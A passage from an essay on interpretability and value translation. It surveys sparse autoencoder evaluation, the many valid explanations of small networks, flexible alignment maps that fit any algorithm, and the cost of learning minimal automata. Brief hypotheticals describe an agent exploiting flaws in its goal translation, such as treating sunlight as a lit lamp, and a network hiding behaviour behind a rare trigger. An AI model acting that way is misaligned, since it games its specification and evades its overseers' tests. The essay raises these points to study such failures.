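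One of the versions is only partly random. Its directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which leaves room for a component of up to 0.6 in a direction that training selects. Two random directions in the main model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 would reflect substantial learning. Good scores for this version therefore don't show that random directions are enough. The artificial data support the narrower conclusion that a method can reconstruct the data well and still miss most of the features.

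Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that researchers have collected measures of quality without saying what a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is for. Their ideal is a one-to-one match between latents and concepts. A dictionary with too few latents omits or combines concepts, and one with too many contains duplicates or latents that never become active. In hundreds of autoencoders, they found that the latents contributing most to the activations were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. But the one-to-one ideal assumes that a layer has an appropriate number of concepts, which depends on how finely someone wants to divide the world. Developers who hoped to learn the network's ontology from the dictionary would therefore have to decide part of that ontology beforehand.

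### Many explanations of one small network

A dictionary lists a network's parts, but explaining the network also requires identifying what algorithm it runs and where. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation, using networks small enough to check every candidate.

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match. One can build XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". These use different intermediate results, so it seems reasonable to ask which one the network uses.

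One strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons and connections. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was removed. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and required the gate's value to follow correctly from the gates that feed into it. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations.

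The other strategy starts from an algorithm, searches for its variables in the network, and tests each match with an interchange intervention. For example, if the algorithm is "A or B, but not both" and the network is running on the inputs (0, 0), the intervention can replace the activations that supposedly hold "A or B" with those from a run on (1, 0). In the algorithm, this changes "A or B" from 0 to 1 and leaves "both" at 0, so the output becomes 1. The network passes if its output also becomes 1. It passed every such test for both of the algorithms tried, which together matched it in 159 different places.

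So the circuit, its interpretation, the algorithm and its location were all non-unique. The total of 45,702 explanations probably exaggerates the disagreement, since two circuits count as different even if they differ only by an unimportant neuron. But the two algorithms do have different intermediate steps.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This gives some hope for language models, which have to do many things with the same neurons. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

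Automata theory determines which histories a system must distinguish, but not the steps by which the system computes the distinction. All 45,702 explanations give the same value for XOR, so a goal about the output has the same translation under all of them, but a goal about "A or B" as an intermediate step has no uniquely determined location. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

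### Maps that can match anything

Méloux and colleagues searched for variables in groups of neurons. Searching only there is too restrictive under superposition, because a variable may lie along a direction that involves every neuron in a layer. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a function that matches a network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm. The map transforms each layer's activations reversibly, then assigns separate coordinates of the result to separate variables.

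Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if there is no limit on this transformation, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The match passes every interchange intervention that uses values from real inputs. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
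- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because countably many inputs produce only countably many activations, while a coordinate can take uncountably many values. There is therefore a transformation after which the value of any single coordinate determines the whole input. Any coordinate can then represent any variable in the algorithm, because a lookup table can convert the coordinate's value into the value the algorithm would compute for that variable.

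An intervention replaces one coordinate with its value from another run. In the XOR example, one coordinate now points to the input (1, 0) and the others to (0, 0). Usually no real input produces such a mixture, so the transformation can match it to any unused activation. The proof picks one from which the rest of the network outputs 1, as the algorithm requires. There are uncountably many suitable activations and only countably many mixtures, so each mixture can have its own activation. The transformation therefore carries out the algorithm itself, and the network only needs to be able to produce each output.

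This affects any attempt to show that a network holds a minimal model. Under these assumptions, a network that outputs whether a count is even matches the modulo-4 and modulo-6 counters as perfectly as it matches the two-state machine. The second assumption also excludes a network that has completely merged equivalent histories, because those histories would produce the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers almost surely satisfy this assumption before training. They also found no two inputs with the same activations in the small networks they trained, although some of the differences were small.

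The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned from data. In their first task, a small network receives two pairs of vectors and should output true if the vectors match in both pairs or in neither, and false if they match in only one. With linear maps, an algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which might suggest that the network makes the comparisons early. With non-linear maps, the same algorithm fitted all the layers almost perfectly. A non-linear map even passed more than 80% of intervention tests on a network with random weights.

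The other task uses language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and stops just before naming the person Kristi gives a mango to, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned the task. Non-linear maps still aligned the algorithm with models of all sizes, and every intervention using these maps succeeded on untrained models.

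The map failed when the test sentences used names that were not in its training data, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a variable for their order. The non-linear maps also failed on a third algorithm for the vector task, where they passed only about half of the interventions. The researchers attribute this to the maps' limited capacity. Learned maps are therefore less powerful than the theorem allows, but they can still find an algorithm in a network that doesn't run it.

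### When redundancy is harmless

A defender of canonical models can accept all these results and deny that they matter, because translation can map many internal states to one minimal state. If two maps always give the same minimal state, the translated utilities are identical, so it makes no difference which copy of the lamp we read or whether the network also distinguishes counts 0 and 2.

This is right when the minimal states are known and the inputs are familiar. The experiments that decoded belief states with linear probes met both conditions. Many other probes might have worked equally well, and any of them would have given the same utilities.

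A stronger version of the defence needs no probe. It applies the Myhill-Nerode construction to the network itself, by restarting it from each internal state and grouping the states that behave the same under every continuation. The resulting grouping is unique, however many copies or overlapping directions the network contains. If we could carry this out, redundancy would not stop us from finding the network's own minimal model.

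The difficulties begin when copies disagree. The two activations for the lamp always matched in training, but they respond to different things:

| Situation | Switch copy (s) | Brightness copy (b) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch on, bulb burnt out | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Switch off, wall in sunlight | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Every probe of the form w·s + (1 − w)·b is perfect on the first two rows, but the probes disagree on the last two. An agent that uses such a probe to choose actions may bring about the unfamiliar situations itself. With w = 0, opening the curtains counts as turning on the lamp. This is a small version of ARC's worry about cameras, where an accurate reading and a misleading one agree on every case people can check.

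This problem remains even when states are grouped by behaviour. When the copies disagree, the network may go on to behave differently than it would from either "on" or "off". Its minimal model then has a third state, and a goal defined only for "on" and "off" gives that state no value. The grouping is still unique, but it produces a different model from the one people used to state the goal.

Redundancy also matters to anyone who wants to change a concept rather than read it. Suppose the network acts as if the lamp is on whenever either copy is 1. A developer sets s to 0 to correct a mistake, and a probe on s now reads "off", but the network behaves as before because b is still 1. Barez and colleagues recommend removing the feature that represents a concept and testing whether the concept disappears from the model's responses. If it doesn't, the network may express the concept through other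 features. They also recommend testing whether the feature can produce the behaviour by itself, and whether it affects anything else.

Finally, the defence assumes that someone already has the right map or knows the right states. With a new system, developers have to choose among maps, and Sutter and colleagues' result means that a good fit may be no evidence that a map is right. With a sufficiently flexible map, developers could read "the diamond is in the vault" out of a network that has never represented diamonds. The readings would be correct on the examples used to build the map and worthless elsewhere.

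### Narrowing the choice

Limiting alignment maps to linear functions blocks the construction in the proof, because a linear map cannot hold a separate entry for each input. The evidence from the language models favours this limit. As the largest model learned the task with the names, the success of linear maps rose roughly in step with its performance, while the most flexible map succeeded almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes outperformed the model itself, so even they may do part of the task.

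A readout restricted to linear functions can miss what a network stores in a non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers in a helix. The restriction also doesn't determine which copy of a concept is read, because if s and b are two copies, w·s + (1 − w)·b is linear in them for every w.

Interventions can help with that choice. If changing s alters the network's later behaviour and changing b does not, the network is using the switch copy. Interventions alone are not enough, since the maps for untrained networks and both XOR algorithms also passed them. They are much more convincing when the map is simple and works on new kinds of input, and when the same search fails on an untrained network. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify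 leaving out any component. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, because rejecting an algorithm for using one extra neuron seems arbitrary.

Another option is to change the network. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2026 that trains a language model together with its autoencoder and keeps the decoder directions at right angles to each other. This makes the breakdown into features unique, because several sparse combinations can produce the same activation only when directions overlap. The method is promising for developers who can retrain the system, but it does not show what the original network represented.

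Many of these researchers would settle for a description that suits the task. Leask and colleagues advise trying dictionaries of several sizes, and in their tests the best size for detecting a concept varied across datasets. Méloux and colleagues see a case for judging an explanation by whether it lets people predict and control the network, rather than by whether it is unique. Barez and colleagues think that if the concept is known in advance, methods trained on labelled examples may be more reliable than a sparse autoencoder, which finds features without labels.

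This is sensible advice for someone who wants to read one concept, but it makes the reading depend partly on the labels rather than on the network's structure alone. A developer who wants to read whether there is light in the room can include some burnt-out bulbs among the examples, which rules out a probe on the switch. If the developer never thinks of burnt-out bulbs, the probe may end up on either copy.

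## What it costs to find the minimal model

Translating through a canonical model would not require the labelled examples needed to read a concept with a probe, because behaviour alone determines the target. But somebody would have to compute the minimal model and each system's map to it. The work required depends on whether they start with a complete list of a model's states and transitions, a system they can experiment on, or only a record of what a system did.

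### When the whole model is written down

Hopcroft's algorithm minimises a deterministic automaton with n states and k input letters in time O(kn log n), as Cécé notes in *Bisimulations over DLTS in O(m.log n)-time* (2013). For a million states and two letters, this is about 40 million basic steps, which take seconds on a laptop. Probabilistic models are not much harder to minimise. *Distributed Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (2022) cites a method by Valmari and Franceschinis that merges the equivalent states of a Markov chain in time O(m log n), where m is the number of transitions.

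Comparing two automata is faster still. Hopcroft and Karp's algorithm assumes that the two start states are equivalent and works out which other states would then have to be equivalent. For the modulo-4 and modulo-6 counters, it first puts the two 0s in one group. Reading a 1 moves both counters from 0 to 1, so the two 1s must also share a group, and so on. After eight merges, the ten states form two groups, even and odd. No group contains two different displays, so the counters behave the same. Each merge reduces the number of groups by one, so there are always fewer merges than states. According to *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* (2009), the running time is almost proportional to the total number of states.

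These algorithms need an explicit list of states, and a neural network doesn't come with one. Even if each unit of a 100-unit recurrent network could only be on or off, the network would have about 10³⁰ possible states. An algorithm whose running time grows only linearly with the number of states would still be too slow.

### Learning by asking questions

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns a minimal automaton without access to the system's internals. It relies on a teacher who answers membership queries, about whether the system accepts a particular word, and equivalence queries, about whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample, which is a word that either the automaton or the system accepts, but not both.

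Colcombet, Petrişan and Stabile (2020), in *Learning automata and transducers*, describe L* as maintaining two sets of words. The words in Q stand for states, and the words in T are tests that might tell states apart. Both sets start with only the empty word. Suppose the system accepts words with an even number of 1s. The learner asks about these words:

| Word | Accepted? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
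| empty | yes | start state, E |
| 0 | yes | looks like E |
| 1 | no | matches no known state, so add a new state, O |
| 10 | no | looks like O |
| 11 | yes | looks like E |

Every transition now leads to a known state, so the learner proposes the two-state machine, and the teacher confirms it. The whole process takes five membership queries and one equivalence query.

A machine with more states shows why the learner needs counterexamples. Suppose the system is the modulo-4 counter, and the learner sees only a light that is on when the count is a multiple of 4. The light is on at the start and off after 1, 10 and 11, so the learner proposes a two-state machine in which the first 1 turns the light off for good. The teacher replies with the counterexample 1111, and the learner adds 11 and 111 to Q.

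The light is off after 1, 11 and 111, so they look like one state. But one more 1 turns the light on after 111 and not after 11, so they can't all be the same state. The learner therefore adds the test "enter a 1, then look" to T, which separates 111 from the other two. The words 1 and 11 still look alike, but one more 1 turns them into 11 and 111, which now look different, so the learner adds "enter two 1s, then look". The four words in Q now all behave differently, and the next proposal is correct. As Colcombet and colleagues point out, each new test refines the grouping of words until it matches Myhill and Nerode's equivalence.

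Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager report in *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning* that the best algorithms of this kind need O(kn² + n log m) queries, where m is the length of the longest counterexample. At most n − 1 of these are equivalence queries. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth if an equivalence query counts as about n/2 ordinary queries.

This is feasible when the system is a computer program, but translation also needs a minimal model of the person's ontology. For a model with 1,000 states and two actions, kn² is two million. A person answering one question every ten seconds, without sleeping, would take about 230 days, and every answer would have to be right.

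L* also works for other kinds of automata. Colcombet and colleagues give a general version, FunL*, that uses almost the same conditions as the existence proof for minimal automata, adding only a form of finiteness that guarantees the process ends. It builds one set of states from Q, which describes pasts, and another from T, which describes futures, with an arrow from one to the other. The learner can propose an automaton exactly when this arrow is an isomorphism, because the two sets can then be treated as one. *CALF* (van Heerdt, Sammartino and Silva, 2017) had earlier connected learning, testing and minimisation in a categorical framework, but it provided the data structures without a complete algorithm. *A Categorical Framework for Learning Generalised Tree Automata* (2020) set out to supply one. So the properties that give a class of models a unique minimum are nearly enough to give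 it a learning algorithm too, if there is a teacher.

### The combination lock

Without equivalence queries, learning can take exponentially long. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (Ron and Rubinfeld, 1997) describes Angluin's 1981 example, a combination lock with two buttons that opens only after one particular sequence of n presses. All other sequences produce the same output.

A wrong guess rules out only one combination, so a learner may have to try nearly all 2ⁿ of them. A lock with 40 presses needs only about 40 states, but it has about 1.1 trillion combinations. At a thousand attempts per second, trying them all would take 35 years. Until the lock opens, it behaves exactly like a one-state machine that never opens. A single equivalence query would be enough, because any counterexample to the one-state machine is a sequence that opens the lock.

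In practice, engineers replace the teacher with a set of tests. As *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) notes, for any finite set of tests, some incorrect machine passes them all, so a test set can give a guarantee only under an assumption about the system. A common assumption is that the system has at most k more states than the proposed model. The W-method, which *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) describes, goes to each known state, tries every sequence of up to k + 1 inputs, and then runs tests to identify the state reached. With ten possible inputs and k = 5, that means trying about 1.1 million sequences from each known state.

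Most systems are easier to learn than combination locks. Ron and Rubinfeld prove that a learner needs no teacher if random actions soon reach every state. Their algorithm's running time is polynomial in the cover time, the number of random steps that gives at least an even chance of visiting every state. Kruger and colleagues report that in practical applications, one or two inputs are often enough to tell any two states apart. They give an algorithm that needs no equivalence queries when a bound on the number of inputs needed is known.

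These results are encouraging for ordinary software. But Ron and Rubinfeld's learner must be given a limit on the cover time, and it can't estimate one efficiently because a lock looks the same as a one-state machine. For a network that might have learned to behave differently after a rare trigger, assuming that every state is easy to reach would exclude the state behind that trigger, which matters most.

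### Learning from a record alone

Sometimes experiments are impossible or too dangerous, and the learner has only a record of past behaviour. The natural goal is then to find the smallest automaton consistent with the record, but there may be more than one.

Suppose the record shows that the next press of a switch turned a lamp on after history A but not after history B, and that the record stops at history C. A and B must lead to different states. C could lead to the same state as either of them, and each choice may give an equally small automaton. This ambiguity arises because a lack of evidence for a difference, like closeness, isn't transitive. C can match both A and B even though they don't match each other. Equivalence is transitive, so the ambiguity can't arise when the complete behaviour is known.

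Choosing which histories to merge is like colouring a graph so that no two connected points have the same colour. Each history is a point, a line connects two histories that the record shows to be different, and each colour is a state. *Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) explains a construction by Zhang that turns any graph into a set of examples. The graph can be coloured with K colours exactly when some automaton with K + 1 states fits the examples. Graph colouring is NP-complete, so no fast method can solve every case unless P = NP. The paper also shows that deciding whether an automaton of a given size fits is still NP-complete when the record is a single run of a machine with two inputs and two outputs.

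Gold and Angluin established the basic hardness result in 1978. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022) point out in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* that Gold's proof was about machines with outputs on their transitions, and they give a corrected proof for ordinary automata with a two-letter alphabet.

Accepting a somewhat larger automaton doesn't help in the worst case. Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014), in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, prove that for any constant ε above zero, it is NP-hard to tell a sample of n bits that fits an automaton with n^ε states from one that needs at least n^(1−ε). For ε = 0.1 and a million bits, these numbers are about 4 and 250,000, though the theorem is about growth rather than any particular size. A learner can always build an automaton of roughly n states by memorising the sample as a tree, and no fast method is guaranteed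 to do much better.

These are worst-case results, and fast methods exist for sufficiently informative records. Van Rossem and Saxe's network trained on such a record, which contained every sequence of up to ten bits. Ron and Rubinfeld also cite work by Freund and colleagues on learning typical automata without choosing the inputs. In a typical automaton, the transitions can be arbitrary but the outputs are random. The hardness results therefore rule out a general guarantee for passive learning, but they don't show that it usually fails.

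### Infinitely many predictive states

World models that predict with probabilities add a more basic difficulty, because the ε-transducer often has infinitely many states. In the hidden-bit environment, L* would keep finding new states and never finish. Rounding the states would make their number finite, but it could still be large. The beliefs for Mess3 lie in a triangle, and a grid with a spacing of 0.01 divides it into roughly 5,000 cells. For beliefs that vary in ten dimensions, even a spacing of 0.1 gives up to 10 billion cells.

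One alternative is to look for the smallest hidden-state model. Rosas and colleagues note that nobody has fully solved this problem even for hidden Markov models, which have no actions, although some algorithms handle particular cases. *Minimum Probabilistic Finite State Learning Problem on Finite Data Sets* (2015) finds small probabilistic models from a finite record by integer programming, a type of optimisation that can also take exponentially long.

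The linear version of L* is more promising. FunL* covers weighted automata, for which it requires finitely many dimensions rather than finitely many states. In the hidden-bit environment, every predictive state is a vector in a two-dimensional space. A learner that could query exact probabilities would find that space and stop. Ron and Rubinfeld cite a 1994 result implying that probabilistic automata can be learned exactly from equivalence queries and queries that return probabilities.

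This gives value translation a target that a learner could reach in finite time. The coordinates would be arbitrary, but a utility function that respects mixtures would still carry over. Getting the exact probabilities is harder. If the learner estimates them from experiments, it needs tens of thousands of trials to distinguish 0.50 from 0.51, and no number of trials can confirm that two probabilities are equal. A language model outputs its next-token probabilities, which removes the sampling error. But its predictions only approximate those of any small process, so the learner would keep finding extra dimensions and have to decide which ones to ignore.

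Nobody can answer an equivalence query exactly for a large language model either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. A model that reads only a limited amount of text has a finite minimal automaton, but this is little help if the automaton could be anywhere near that large.

### Automata from trained networks

Extraction from small networks has improved considerably. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained networks to control an agent that reads, writes and moves on an unlimited grid of symbols. The networks learned from records of an expert program's observations and actions, which did not include its internal states. Networks trained to add numbers of up to three digits worked on 5,000-digit numbers, and those trained to multiply numbers of up to five digits worked on 1,000-digit numbers.

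The most ambitious expert was a 15-state universal interpreter, which can run any program written on the grid. The researchers trained a network with 4,335 parameters on 75 records, covering five programs and inputs of at most five symbols. The trained network handled inputs of up to 500 symbols, the longest they tried, and ran five programs that were not in the training records.

The researchers extract a finite controller from the trained network and prove that it behaves exactly like the expert. For one version of the network, extraction only requires choosing the most probable next state and action at each step. They give eight proofs of equivalence, covering arithmetic and the interpreter. These proofs apply to the extracted controllers. To show that the networks themselves are exact, the researchers also need assumptions about stability, which they support with experiments.

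This is probably the clearest case so far of someone training a network and then recovering its algorithm with a proof. Several features made it easier than extracting a world model from an existing AI system. The parameter count implies that the network's state was a vector of 15 numbers, as many as the expert had states. The researchers could also check the extracted controller against the expert, whereas nobody has a correct controller to compare with a language model. Papazov and colleagues also cite a proof that, when a task limits which inputs can occur, no method can learn every such controller from a reasonable number of short records.

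The controller's 15 states also cover only part of the system's state. A goal about the answer to a calculation concerns the symbols on the grid, which those 15 states don't record. The full state includes the grid, and because the interpreter can run any program, no algorithm can decide in general whether two full states will lead to the same behavior.

Transformers are harder to treat this way, since they don't carry a single state from one step to the next. One can run L* on a transformer using only its inputs and outputs, with tests instead of a teacher, but the tests can miss behavior that only a rare input sequence triggers.

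### Settling for less than the whole model

If small errors are acceptable, random tests can replace the teacher. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) states the general theorem that any class a learner can learn efficiently and exactly with both types of query can also be learned from membership queries and random examples, if the learner only has to be probably and approximately correct. For example, a proposed model that is wrong on at least one input in 1,000 has less than a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests. If utilities span a range R and the translation is wrong in a proportion ε of situations, the average error is at most εR.

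Like a probe's average error, this guarantee can hide a rare but serious mistake, and an agent seeking high utility will be drawn to any bad outcome that the translation wrongly rates as good. The guarantee is therefore much more useful for predicting what an agent will usually see than for giving the agent a goal.

A developer could instead model only what matters for one goal. In the corridor with a lamp, someone who cares only about the lamp needs two states instead of eight. With four actions, kn² falls from 256 to 16. The small model predicts the lamp exactly for every course of action, so it is sufficient for a goal about the lamp. It doesn't guarantee anything about what else the agent might do to keep the lamp on. The developer must also be able to observe the lamp in both systems, which is easy for a lamp but not for a diamond that someone may have replaced with a fake. A goal that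 depends on more of the world needs a larger model, so this approach helps less with broad goals.

Factored models can cover more while keeping kn² small. Twenty independent lamps with a switch each have 2²⁰ joint states, so kn² is about 20 trillion. Learning a separate two-state model for each lamp reduces the total across all twenty models to 1,600, with no loss of accuracy.

If the parts aren't independent, the error depends on how much information they share. Suppose two parts share I units of information, measured with natural logarithms. By Pinsker's inequality, treating them as independent changes the probability of any event by at most √(I/2), so it changes an expected utility by at most R√(I/2). In the example of two lamps, exactly one of which is on, I is 0.69 and R is 1, so the bound is 0.59, close to the actual error of 0.5. The bound applies to beliefs at a single moment, and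 errors may build up over a long plan.

Developers also have to find the parts. The method in *From monoliths to modules* looks for the smallest group of variables that can stand alone. Thirty variables form about a billion possible groups, so the search would again require exponential computation unless the developers already have a good idea of how the world divides into parts.
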